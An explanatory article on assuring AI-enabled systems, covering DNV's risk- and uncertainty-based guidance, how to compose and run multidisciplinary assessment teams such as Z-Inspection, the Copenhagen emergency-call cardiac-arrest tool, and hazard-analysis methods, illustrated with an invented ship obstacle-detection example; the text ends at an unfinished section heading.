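# Assuring AI-enabled systems with multidisciplinary teams and a risk- and uncertainty-based approach

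## What assurance is and why it starts from risk and uncertainty

Assurance means giving people good reason to rely on a system. The international standard for systems and software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A note to the definition, which the cybersecurity company NCC Group (2026) reproduces in its slides, adds that assurance is by definition about a claim. For example, a lift inspector assures the specific claim that a particular lift will carry eight people without falling, and cites load tests and maintenance records as the grounds.

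Assurance is older than AI. Interest in structured safety arguments grew considerably after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*). Such arguments later became common for medical devices, software and road vehicles. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, has applied the same idea to AI since 2023. It uses teams from several disciplines and directs their effort according to risk, which it takes to include uncertainty.

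An AI component is a unit of software, built from models, data and algorithms, that performs a task inside a larger system. The program that reads number plates at a car park is one example. An AI-enabled system is any system that contains or relies on an AI component, including the people and equipment that work with it. In the car park, the system includes the camera, the barrier and the attendant who lets a driver through when the program misreads a plate.

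### A camera that watches for obstacles

An invented ship with a lookout system will serve as an example. A camera films the water ahead, a detection model (the AI component) picks out anything that looks like a boat, a buoy or a swimmer, and an alarm on the bridge warns the crew, who decide whether to change course. The ship and its figures are illustrative, but the technology is plausible. DNV's *AI on Watch* describes a 24-hour hackathon the company held in March 2025 on detecting objects at sea for autonomous ships.

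Suppose the developers test the model on images that contain 1,000 obstacles, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. The model finds 891 of the first group (99%) and 60 of the second (60%). That makes 951 in all, and the maker advertises an accuracy of 95.1%. Now put the model on a ship that meets half its obstacles in fog. It will find 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5% of them. The model is the same and only the weather differs. (Strictly, this illustrative figure is a detection rate. False alarms are a separate count, and a crew that hears too many of them may stop listening.)

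The crew also watch the water and the radar, so they can still avoid some of the 20.5% of obstacles that the model misses. If they catch nine in ten of these, about 2 obstacles in 100 go unnoticed. If they have come to trust the alarm after some quiet months and catch only three in ten, about 14 in 100 go unnoticed. These figures are again illustrative, but they show that the rate of unnoticed obstacles can rise sevenfold with no change in the model, and no test of the model alone could reveal the increase. Even the nine in ten figure is doubtful, since fog that hides a kayak from the camera tends to hide it from the crew as well.

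DNV's article *AssuranceOps*, which uses a ship's vision model as its example, lists similar sources of trouble: fog and glare, gradual wear of the sensor, new ports with unfamiliar objects, and operators who rely on the automation in unexpected ways. But even a mediocre detector can make a ship safer if the crew use it to supplement their own lookout. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of DNV's guidance in the trade magazine Operations Engineer, says that the effect of a component's characteristics on people can only be understood at the level of the system. It adds that giving a component more autonomy sometimes lowers the overall risk, where the component does the task better or faster than a person would.

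### Claims, hazards and risk

Several further terms recur in the work, and the same ship supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | On the illustrative ship |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Anyone whose interests the system can affect, including people who never use it | A kayaker in the harbour |
| Claim | A statement about the system that can be true or false and that someone needs to rely on | "The crew receive a warning in time to avoid any small boat ahead" |
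| Assurance case | A structured argument that links a top claim to evidence and explicit assumptions | A document that argues from image tests, sea trials and crew drills to that claim |
| Defeater | A specific doubt that, if true, would overturn a claim or a step in the argument | "The test images contain hardly any kayaks" |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The ship is closing on a boat that neither the alarm nor the crew has noticed |
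| Operating conditions | The range of environments, inputs and uses for which the claims should hold | Coastal waters, day and night, with visibility above 500 metres |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once protective measures are in place | What could still go wrong after the owner orders ships to slow down in fog |

Experts do not agree on what risk is, as DNV's *Uncertainty and climate risk* acknowledges. DNV's *Risk and Safety* defines it as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about whether they will occur, how often and how severely. For the ship, the risk is a possible collision together with everything the owner does not know about when, how often and how badly it could happen. ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, defines risk more briefly as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Safety is then freedom from risk that is not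 tolerable, so some risk remains and somebody has to say how much is tolerable.

An older engineering definition of risk is severity combined with probability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, takes this definition from a military safety standard. The two definitions can lead to different assessments when the probability is based on weak knowledge. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out that a number does not show how it was obtained, and that calculations carry forward the number but not the quality of the knowledge behind it.

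The illustrative ship shows what gets lost. Some of the uncertainty about it is aleatory, meaning variation in outcomes that remains however much is known: whether a kayak crosses the bow on a given evening is of this kind. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and that more evidence can reduce it. The model's 60% detection rate in fog rests on 100 obstacles, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 60 successes in 100 runs from about 50% to about 70%. Another thousand foggy images would narrow it. But the interval allows only for the size of the sample. If all 100 obstacles came from one foggy morning in one harbour, the arithmetic would be identical and the figure would be worth far less. Strength of knowledge is the name for a judgement of how well data, models, assumptions and expert agreement support a probability or claim, and here it is weak. (Risk scientists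 have criteria for calling it strong, which come into play when a team ranks its risks.)

Kapusta and colleagues take this into account by asking whether the known residual risks are acceptable and whether "the risks related to the understanding of risks" are too. DNV instead includes ignorance in its definition of risk, so assessors cannot leave it out by filling in a probability.

Definitions of assurance vary too. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, defines it as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout the life of an AI-enabled system, so that the system operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders. The Defense Department framework, which shares an author with MITRE's paper, follows ISO in defining assurance as grounds for confidence, but specifies that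 the confidence must be that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its lifecycle. Both American texts therefore make usefulness part of assurance, whereas ISO leaves the claim open, so a team could assure safety alone. Kapusta and colleagues also write of "sufficient" confidence where ISO has "justified", and count a system as assured once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case. "Justified" is more demanding, because people can be confident enough to accept a case on poor grounds.

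### Five difficulties and the answers to them

In a November 2025 talk, Andreas Hafver, who leads a research team on assurance at DNV, set out why AI-enabled systems are hard to assure. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Norwegian for "A framework for safe use and quality assurance of AI"), the slides from the talk (Hafver, 2025), pairs five difficulties with answers: complexity with a systems approach, constant change with continuous or frequent updating, a wide range of concerns with a multidisciplinary approach, gaps in knowledge with a risk- and uncertainty-based approach, and divided responsibility with modularity. The list is terse, so most of the reasoning behind it has to come from other work.

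The clearest example of complexity is an autonomous ferry that McGeorge and Glomsrud helped to assure. The ferry must keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles. Its motion planner can ensure this only if someone has configured it with a valid route and a sensible minimum distance, if it receives data on all the obstacles and the ferry's own state, and if the positioning system moves the ferry where the planner directs. If a deployer enters the wrong distance, the planner can't ensure safe separation even when every sensor works perfectly. Because safe separation depends on how these parts work together, a team has to study the system.

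Constant change matters because conventional certificates are designed for systems that degrade slowly. When announcing its AI guidance, DNV (2023) wrote that its certificates usually last three to five years, but that each new data point could invalidate one issued for an AI-enabled system. This is too strong for a model frozen at release, which stays the same until someone retrains it. But the harbour, the lens and the crew's habits still change, so a fixed expiry date remains a poor fit.

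Assurance needs several disciplines because the concerns are so varied. Hafver's slides cover crashes, harmful output, cyberattack, the energy and water that data centres use, the working conditions of people who label data, copyright, privacy and fair treatment, and no single profession covers all of these. Kapusta and colleagues explain why having a separate expert sign off on each concern fails. In their scenario, a penetration-testing team checks the software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither asks whether someone could feed the AI component a subtly altered input that makes the robot move dangerously, so the system passes both reviews with the vulnerability intact. The experts may not even notice the gap, since security specialists talk of threats and exploits, safety engineers of hazards and mishaps, and ethics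 or legal offices of compliance and bias.

Some concerns also conflict. On the illustrative ship, keeping the camera's footage to retrain the model would improve detection, but it would also mean storing pictures of people on the quay. An engineer can estimate the improvement, a privacy lawyer can say what the law permits, and the people on the quay may have their own view. Hafver's example of a trade-off that assurance should give the parties a basis for settling is the one between accuracy and privacy.

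*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) gives some further support for looking beyond software engineering. It compares how people have assured human organisations, software and AI since about 1980, and reports that some principles for assuring human organisations map onto AI-enabled systems more directly than they do by way of software assurance. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and its test was a workshop in which practitioners judged whether the mapping looked right.

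When a technology has a long record, engineers can count past failures, and standards can prescribe how much testing each level of danger requires. McGeorge and Glomsrud reject such prescriptions for fast-moving technology, arguing that past experience no longer shows them to be valid. A risk- and uncertainty-based approach instead directs a team's limited effort to where the combination of possible harm and lack of knowledge is greatest. In the ferry project, for example, the team set aside the inner details of the positioning system, which includes thrusters, power supply and controls. The system is very complex, but it had already been through assurance and had a proven track record. The team focused instead on the autonomous navigation, where they judged the uncertainty to be greatest.

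The same project had the most trouble with divided responsibility. The team first tried to build a single assurance case for safe navigation but found this impractical because the argument needed too many nodes and dependencies, and the companies responsible for the parts did not necessarily want to disclose all the details to each other. The team therefore used a modular approach, in which each party assures its own part and states what that part guarantees and under which assumptions. The team then checks that every assumption has a matching guarantee elsewhere.

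DNV's list of challenges has grown since October 2023, when the company named four in an announcement and did not include gaps in knowledge. DNV then proposed mapping the stakeholders to address the wide range of concerns, whereas Hafver now proposes a multidisciplinary approach. This looks more like a shift of emphasis than a new doctrine, since the guidance announced in 2023 already contained a risk-based principle.

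### DNV's recommended practice

That guidance is DNV-RP-0671, listed in a standards catalogue as DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a document of 73 pages dated 1 September 2023. A recommended practice is advice that a company may adopt, and it has no legal force of its own. This one rests on six principles:

- Stakeholder focus: find out who the stakeholders are and concentrate on what matters to them.
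- Evidence-based argumentation: organise what the team knows into an argument that others can check.
- Systems approach: uncover behaviour that emerges only when the parts interact in a particular setting.
- Risk-based approach: choose what to assure according to uncertainty, gaps in knowledge and the possible effects on stakeholders.
- Modularity: divide the work into manageable pieces that different parties can take on.
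- Lifecycle perspective: protect stakeholders' interests for as long as the system exists.

"Multidisciplinary" is not one of the six names, though stakeholder focus and the systems approach imply it. A team that takes the kayaker, the crew and the port authority seriously will soon need people who understand boating, watchkeeping and law, and a team that models the whole ship will need more than machine-learning engineers. But none of the six specifies who should do the work, so a firm could go through them with a narrow team and believe it had complied. The Defense Department framework is no stricter, as it leaves roles and responsibilities to the developer's organisation.

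The process has four steps, which DNV describes as iterative. First, the team defines the assurance basis, which describes the system, the stakeholders' interests and the initial claims. Second, it plans how to support each claim, based on the risks and the gaps in knowledge. Third, it substantiates the claims with evidence from tests, simulation and monitoring. Finally, it evaluates the risks, asking whether the evidence justifies confidence, and changes the system if it does not. For the illustrative ship, the team might start with the claim about small boats, identify fog as the condition it knows least about, collect more foggy images, run trials with a real crew, and end with an order to slow down in poor visibility. Because that order changes the system, the team would then repeat the steps.

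The document's scope excludes the organisations involved, including their management systems and work processes. An owner who lets crews skip their training could therefore undermine a ship's assurance case in a way the document does not cover.

### The position paper of 2026

In March 2026 DNV followed the recommended practice with a position paper of almost the same name. Its main thesis, as DNV (2026) announced it, is that risk management and assurance methods from safety-critical industries already provide a sound starting point for trustworthy AI. But the paper also argues that a one-time assessment is no longer enough, because AI does not behave as a fixed, predictable component.

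The paper names four foundations: a model of the whole system with its people and surroundings, a modular risk model that accounts for uncertainty, arguments that tie claims to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. DNV's page for the paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, adds that the old methods must be paired with the routines software teams already use to release and monitor their models. It places risk at four levels: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. The governance level begins to address the organisational issues that the 2023 document leaves out.

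The ferry project partly supports the main thesis. It built its method entirely from existing pieces, including hazard analysis, contracts between software modules and assurance cases. However, it had to invent the way of combining them, because the familiar single assurance case had failed when the project tried to use it. "Methods are available" is therefore a fair description of the parts, but rather less so of the combined approach.

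DNV has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells assurance services and, according to its *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, expects better tools of this kind to open up a market for them. The full recommended practice requires an account and a subscription on DNV's Veracity platform, according to its download page, and the position paper is available only on request. Any open discussion of either document therefore has to rely on DNV's public pages, summaries of them and papers by its staff, which describe the method far more fully than they report results from using it.

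## Putting the team together

DNV's six principles don't specify who should do the work. A practical way to decide is to identify the claims that someone needs to rely on and ask who could tell if each one were false.

One claim about the illustrative ship is that its crew receive a warning in time to avoid any small boat ahead. For this to be true, the model has to detect the boat, which a machine-learning engineer can check. An officer has to notice the alarm and take it seriously, and a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, is most likely to know when officers won't. The ship has to have room to turn, which a navigator can judge. Small boats also have to be roughly where the owner expects them, and the people who paddle them know most about that.

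If nobody on the team could tell that a claim was false, the team needs another member who could. If an ethicist joins and finds no claim to check, the list of claims is probably too short and is missing one about who bears the danger.

For the whole ship, this might produce a team of eight. The problems in the table are as invented as the ship.

| Member | A problem that the other members would probably miss |
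|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Many test images come from the same voyages as the training images, so the 99% detection rate in clear weather is too flattering |
| Safety engineer | The camera and the radar display share a power supply, so one fault removes both |
| Human factors specialist | After a week of false alarms, officers silence the alarm before they look up |
| Navigator | The warning leaves time to turn in open water, but in the dredged channel the ship has no room to turn |
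| Security specialist | Anyone who gets into the crew's wireless network can replace the model with another |
| Lawyer | The owner plans to cut the number of people on watch, which the rules on keeping a lookout may forbid |
| Ethicist | A setting that ignores small objects spares the crew false alarms and puts the extra danger on kayakers |
| Kayaker | The local club trains at dusk, without lights, in water that the owner's charts mark as empty |

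The roles overlap more than the table suggests, since any experienced navigator will have met an alarm that everyone ignores. A small company may not be able to pay for eight people, but one person can cover two rows if they can tell when the claims in both are false.

One weakness of the method is that it starts from claims somebody has already written. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) argues that hazards are real features of the world, but that people choose how to describe them and for whom they matter. For example, an analyst could treat a chemical store as a danger of explosion, polluted groundwater, slow poisoning or failures that spread to neighbouring plants. If an explosives expert drafts the claims alone, the team may never recruit anyone who understands groundwater. The paper has no data on teams, but its argument is a good reason to bring in the kayaker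 before the claims are settled, and to check the team's membership again whenever the claims change.

### Separate reports or a joint account

The members of a multidisciplinary team each study the system from their own field and report separately. In an interdisciplinary team, they have to produce a joint account. (Usage is loose. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, call their approach "interdisciplinary" in a footnote and "multidisciplinary" in their conclusion.)

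Separate reports are quick because specialists don't have to wait for each other, and each can apply their own field's standards in full. However, the reports can miss problems that involve more than one field, as in Kapusta and colleagues' robot scenario. On the illustrative ship, the security specialist might report that an intruder could replace the model, and the safety engineer might report that the radar backs the model up. Neither would ask whether the intruder could also reach the radar display until they talked to each other.

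Producing a joint account takes time. Eight people form 28 pairs who may need to understand each other, 15 form 105, and 40 form 780. Reaching agreement can also oversimplify people's views. Zicari and colleagues had their experts fit every concern into a common framework, and they admit that this lost some ethical nuance.

A team can have some of both if its specialists work separately first and then have to reconcile their findings. The best-documented process of this kind for AI is Z-Inspection.

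### Z-Inspection, step by step

Z-Inspection began in late 2018. According to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), some computer scientists tried to apply the European Union's ethics guidelines to a real AI system and found that they could judge its technical properties but not the medical or ethical questions. So they recruited people who could answer those questions. The experts are now an international group who volunteer their time or contribute as part of their research. The assessments are voluntary and non-binding.

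By 2023 they had assessed four healthcare systems and one outside medicine, a model that maps heathland from satellite images. Van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues (2026) describe that assessment, a pilot with the Dutch province of Friesland, in *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment*.

The process has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve, and the middle one contains most of the work:

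1. The organisers find out who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether any important stakeholder is missing. They check for conflicts of interest, pick the experts and decide how much of the system's surroundings to include.
2. In workshops, the system's owners explain it and the experts question them. Together they write socio-technical scenarios, which are accounts of who uses the system, what each person expects from it and what happens when they use it.
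3. The experts split into working groups by background. Each group lists the problems it sees, in its own words and independently of the other groups.
4. The groups translate their lists into a fixed vocabulary. This usually comes from the EU guidelines, which have four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more specific requirements, such as transparency and accountability.
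5. A few members from every group, known as mappers, merge the lists into one that they can all accept.
6. The team checks the owners' claims against evidence and revises the list if necessary.
7. The team recommends changes to the owners and, where needed, arranges to monitor the system over time.

When two values conflict, the team also classifies the conflict. A "true dilemma" would arise in any AI system with the same task, a "dilemma in practice" comes from this particular system's features, and a "false dilemma" can be resolved with a known technical fix. The team advises that owners with a true dilemma should say openly which value they have favoured, while those with a dilemma in practice might collect more data.

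Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members. Their sample team has 15: a lead, a rapporteur who keeps the minutes, two people from the organisation that owns the system, three domain experts, three technical experts, one user representative, two ethicists and two lawyers. They want several experts from the same domain because, for example, clinicians who treat different populations have different concerns. For the illustrative ship, a harbour pilot and a ferry captain would be a similar pair. The sample team includes nobody to represent the people whom the system affects, although the paper lists this role as required.

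### The Copenhagen case

The fullest public example concerns an AI tool at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. During emergency calls, dispatchers there had been failing to recognise about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital, and the chance of survival drops by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. The tool transcribes each call as it happens and estimates from the words whether the patient's heart has stopped. If the estimate passes a threshold, the tool shows the dispatcher an alert, which the dispatcher may ignore.

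The early results were encouraging. Blomberg (2019) tested the tool retrospectively on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The tool flagged 84.1% of the arrests (its sensitivity), while dispatchers had recognised 72.5%, according to *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a summary in the trade press. The tool's median recognition time was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly did not flag, was slightly worse, at 97.3% against 98.8%.

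None of this showed that dispatchers would do better with the tool. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested that in a randomised trial between September 2018 and December 2019. Eligible live calls that the model flagged were randomly assigned either to show the dispatcher an alert or not. Of the 5,242 calls assigned, 654 were confirmed arrests that met the trial's other criteria. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

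The trial had little room to show a benefit because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned its size around a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect performance would have added only 9.5. A standard 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the tool may help a little. However, dispatchers missed 22 arrests while an alert was on their screens, and a more sensitive model could not have prevented those misses.

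False alarms are one possible explanation. During the trial, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were arrests. At 85.0% sensitivity, it would flag about 944 of those. At 97.4% specificity, it would also flag 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. So 944 of 5,310 alerts, or 17.8%, would be real, which matches the share that Blomberg and colleagues report. A dispatcher would see more than four false alerts for every true one, even though an engineer may be pleased with 97.4% specificity.

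The service put the tool into use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out, and the Z-Inspection team published its first findings in July 2021. About 30 people from computing, ethics, law, social science and medicine took part, in four working groups covering ethics, healthcare, machine learning, and law and healthcare. They excluded the company that built the tool from the assessment to avoid a conflict of interest, and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement with it. As a result, they could not examine the model, but they reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data. They describe the exercise as a self-assessment because the researchers responsible for the tool took part.

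The scenarios follow an emergency call from when a bystander dials until the ambulance crew arrives, and set out what each party wants. The patient's family, for instance, want to know that everyone did everything possible, and may look for someone to blame if the patient dies. This is awkward for the dispatcher, who remains liable for ignoring a correct alert but cannot see why the tool raised it.

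The team ended up with ten issues and nine tensions. Some of the issues lay well outside what the trial had measured:

- The tool missed more arrests when callers spoke no Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not beside the patient.
- Callers did not know that software was analysing their words.
- Nobody had settled whether the tool was legally a medical device.
- Dispatchers had no clear rule about when to defer to it.

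The team classified eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, which seems too many. For example, it counted the tension between fairness and accuracy as a true dilemma but attributed it to bias in the training data. By the team's definitions, that sounds like a dilemma in practice.

It also made five preliminary recommendations before it had verified the owners' claims. The owners should help dispatchers understand the tool's predictions, and should either rebalance the training data or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike that data. They should also involve patients and callers, study how the dispatcher's questions affect the model, and ask the authorities whether the tool needs certification. As part of the first recommendation, it suggested that explanations might point to the caller's tone of voice or to breathing sounds. But according to the same paper, the developers had made the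 final version disregard background noise, and it works only on words. The machine-learning group should have caught this inconsistency in a careful reading.

The case can't show that mixing disciplines made the difference, because there was no second team of, say, only engineers to compare with the mixed team. The most important fact about the tool, that it had not clearly helped dispatchers, came from the trial. The team offered explanations for this (distrust, too many false alerts, a badly designed display) but did not test them. It did bring the language problem, the legal question and the callers' lack of consent into one account, which a trial of recognition rates would not have done.

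### What the teams say went wrong

Zicari and colleagues write that the Copenhagen experts would have "discussed interminably" if left to themselves. The experts ended their discussions only by using a fixed vocabulary and having everyone fill in a short form for each issue.

More than 40 experts took part in a later assessment of a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients, and they identified over 50 issues. According to Vetter and colleagues, this was more than one person could keep in mind, and the working groups had described similar problems in different jargon. The mappers tried sorting the issues by the seven EU requirements, but the groups had filed similar issues under very different requirements. The mappers then built a language-processing tool to suggest which descriptions overlapped, and settled the list by discussion. They say the tool helped a lot, though they have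 used it only once.

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their assessments lacked experts on human behaviour, human–machine interaction and interface design, even though problems in these areas kept coming up. In Copenhagen, the central puzzle was why trained people did not act on an alert, yet none of the roughly 30 participants who examined it specialised in the subject. A team that started from the claim "dispatchers recognise more arrests with the tool" and asked who could tell if it was false would have recruited such a specialist early.

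Unpaid experts contributed unevenly, and the teams could not find enough qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or simulated attacks. Experts who joined late upset the balance of views, though teams sometimes discovered only midway what knowledge they needed. Because the process's developers are assessing their own work, their accounts of its problems are more convincing than their praise.

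### Domination, token members and mismatched words

Research on ordinary machine-learning projects shows similar problems among collaborators. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and Lewis (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations and compared these accounts with earlier literature. Teams had the most trouble deciding what the system must do, agreeing on the quality and quantity of training data, and integrating the data scientists' work with the software engineers'. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024), an exploratory case study, also found differences in expertise, unclear duties and a lack of documents specifying the system.

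Interviews can show what goes wrong and how it looks to the people involved, but they can't show how often it happens or whether a different team would have avoided it. Of the 45 people Nahar and Lewis interviewed, 23 were machine learning specialists, only two were domain experts and none were clients. They also studied how people build systems, so their findings apply to assurance only by analogy. Still, the organisations they describe help us recognise three ways a mixed team can fail.

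One problem is that a single discipline or party can dominate. In one organisation, a product team had hired four data scientists from another company to build its model, and clearly held the power in negotiations with them. Z-Inspection's experts found that system owners similarly tended to control the account of how people would use the system. The experts responded by insisting on precise claims that the owners could back with facts, and by keeping the owners' information separate from the team's own. On the illustrative ship, a sign of domination is that every doubt gets the same type of answer. For example, if the team responds to worries about tired officers by ordering more test images, the engineers are in charge.

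Token members are hard to spot from a list of names. Nahar and Lewis describe an eight-person team whose only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. The project trained its model before building the rest of the product, so even the discipline at the centre of the work can end up alone. In Copenhagen the team included patient representatives, but none of the four working groups was theirs, and Vetter and colleagues later wrote that future healthcare assessments would benefit from including patients. A simple check is to ask which claim, test or issue has changed because of each member. Someone who has attended four meetings without changing any is a token member. Another sign is that she receives the minutes but never the drafts.

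Incompatible vocabularies cause both false disagreements and false agreements. The same problem may appear twice in the list under different names, or two people may accept a sentence and find out weeks later that they understood it differently. For example, the Copenhagen paper, which has 40 authors, says that fewer than one in five alerts were correct and calls this "low sensitivity". The model's sensitivity was actually high, at 85.0%, but its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was low. A reader who took the phrase literally would ask for more alerts, when the dispatchers probably needed fewer false ones. A glossary helps, but it is safer to ask members what they would expect to observe if a statement were false, because people who mean different things will usually name different observations.

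### Settling disagreements

Members of a well-chosen team will disagree even when they understand one another's terms, so the team should collect their judgements before they can influence each other. Zicari and colleagues kept their four groups apart because one view might have swayed everyone in a single meeting.

Suppose each member of the ship team writes down, before they meet, how often the crew would fail to notice a kayak in fog. The machine-learning engineer writes 5%, the navigator 10% and the human factors specialist 30%. (The figures are illustrative.) Recording only the average, 15%, would be a mistake, because comparing reasons may reveal that the engineer assumed officers always respond to the alarm, while the specialist assumed they often silence it. The team would then know to investigate how officers respond to the alarm. If the engineer had spoken first, the others might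 have moved towards 5%, and their agreement would have wrongly suggested strong knowledge.

Some disagreements will remain after the discussion, and the team should write them down. Vetter and colleagues found that experts could hold opposite views that both had support in peer-reviewed literature, and they advise stating both. In their work on a tool that helps dermatologists judge skin lesions, one such open disagreement led the owners to rethink the tool's main goal. This advice is in some tension with a process that ends in consensus, because the final list may omit the views of a member who gives way at the last meeting.

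A useful record of dissent gives the objection in the dissenter's own words, the claim it concerns and the evidence that would settle it. For example, the human factors specialist might write that officers will silence the alarm within a month, and that counting silenced alarms during sea trials would show whether she is right. The team then has to address her objection as a defeater in the assurance case.

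Finally, the team needs someone who can settle disagreements. Z-Inspection gives its team lead the task and the authority to bring viewpoints together, but this is less than the power to decide. A team with a ship waiting in port will probably need one named person, chosen before the first dispute, who rules by an agreed date and writes down the reasons. Nobody should rule on their own work, so the model's developer should not decide whether the model's test images are good enough. The ruling settles only what goes into the team's account, and the dissent stays on record beside it so that whoever decides whether to put the system to sea can read both.

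## Finding the risks

Once a team has its members and a way to settle disputes, it can start looking for risks. It first decides what counts as the system, then lists the people the system can affect and what they care about, turns those interests into claims, and asks how each claim could be false. A mistake in the first step does the most lasting damage, because nobody later analyses what was left outside the system.

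### Where the system ends

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises engineers to include within the system boundary whatever they have some control over. In its example, a leak from a nuclear power plant can kill people if the wind carries it to a nearby city. The engineers can't control the wind and may not be able to move the city, so they focus on preventing the leak and assume the worst wind direction.

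On the example ship, this puts the camera, the model, the alarm, the crew, their training and the owner's speed orders inside the boundary. Fog and kayakers are outside it, and the team assumes the worst case for each, thick fog and a kayaker without lights.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, advises assessors to consider the entire system first. Assessors may be tempted to limit the assessment to the model because it is the new part and the easiest to test.

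A narrow boundary also makes it easier to argue that a system is safe. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that people making such an argument may choose a convenient context, narrower than the one where the system will operate, and so exclude some risks. Suppose the ship's maker limits its claims to visibility above 500 metres. That is reasonable if something makes the crew stop relying on the alarm when visibility drops below that. Otherwise, the limit makes the maker's argument easier to defend without reducing the risk to the kayaker.

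The team should therefore write down what it has excluded and why, so that others can object.

### From interests to claims

Leveson and Thomas start from a list of stakeholders, ask what each one values, and rewrite each value as a loss to prevent. A loss can be a death, but it can also be leaked information or a failed mission, if some stakeholder finds it unacceptable. An assurance team can then turn each loss into a claim that evidence could support or refute. For the ship, the result might begin like this (the figures are illustrative):

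| Stakeholder | Interest | Claim | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaker | Getting home unhurt | The ship keeps at least 50 metres away from small boats | The alarm stays silent in fog and the ship keeps its speed |
| Officer on watch | A fair chance to do the job well | The officer can tell when the alarm is unreliable | The display looks the same in fog as in sunshine |
| Person on the quay | Privacy | The owner deletes pictures of people within a day | A technician copies the pictures to retrain the model |
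| Owner | Arriving on time | False alarms delay the ship by less than ten minutes a week | Gulls set off the alarm |

The wording of a hazard affects which causes people look for. One of the ship's hazards is that it is closing on a boat that neither the alarm nor the crew has noticed. Leveson and Thomas would want something more general, such as "the ship comes too close to a small boat", because naming the alarm and the crew draws attention to two causes and away from others, such as a jammed rudder. They also ban the word "unsafe" from descriptions of hazards, since the description should explain what unsafe means. As a rule of thumb, they suggest no more than seven to ten hazards at this level.

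Showing that a system does what its designers intended is different from showing that it harms nobody. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, accuses AI developers of confusing the two and gives the example of an automated car. The designers may require the car to get into the correct lane before a turn. Safety requires that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement while violating the second. Similarly, the ship's alarm might report every object longer than three metres, as claimed, and still fail to report a swimmer.

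### Starting from a part or from a flow

Experienced people can find many problems just by examining a claim, but they tend to find the kinds they have met before. Safety engineers have developed several methods to make the search more systematic.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts and writes down how each could fail and what would happen next. On the ship, salt could blur the lens, a loose cable could cut off the picture, or the alarm's loudspeaker could die. The loudspeaker failure is useful to identify because the crew would hear silence, just as they would if the sea were empty. A simple daily test tone would let them check that the loudspeaker works.

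FMEA suits parts that break at random and at rates that engineers have measured. Khlaaf points out that a software design fault causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and only changing the design removes the fault. Listing failures part by part also draws attention away from problems between parts. The team can and should list "misses a kayak" as a failure of the model, but that entry won't explain why the crew believed the model.

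A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with a flow or function and asks how it could deviate from what the designers intended. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". Take the flow of warnings to the bridge:

- "No" warning leads back to the dead loudspeaker.
- "More" warnings than intended suggests gulls that set off the alarm all night, until an officer mutes it.
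- A "late" warning leaves too little room to turn.
- A warning "other than" the intended one might put the boat on the wrong side of the ship.

FMEA could easily have missed the gulls, since no part has to break for them to cause trouble. But HAZOP can only find departures from an intention, so it works poorly when the intention itself is at fault. If the owner has set the alarm to ignore small objects, a kayak that triggers no warning isn't a deviation. AI components add a further difficulty, because often nobody has specified what they should do in each situation. Adelard gives this as one reason their hazards are so hard to analyse. People have tried to adapt HAZOP, and Khlaaf cites a 2015 version for computer vision, but she counts it among only a few efforts to apply system-safety techniques to AI.

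### Starting from control

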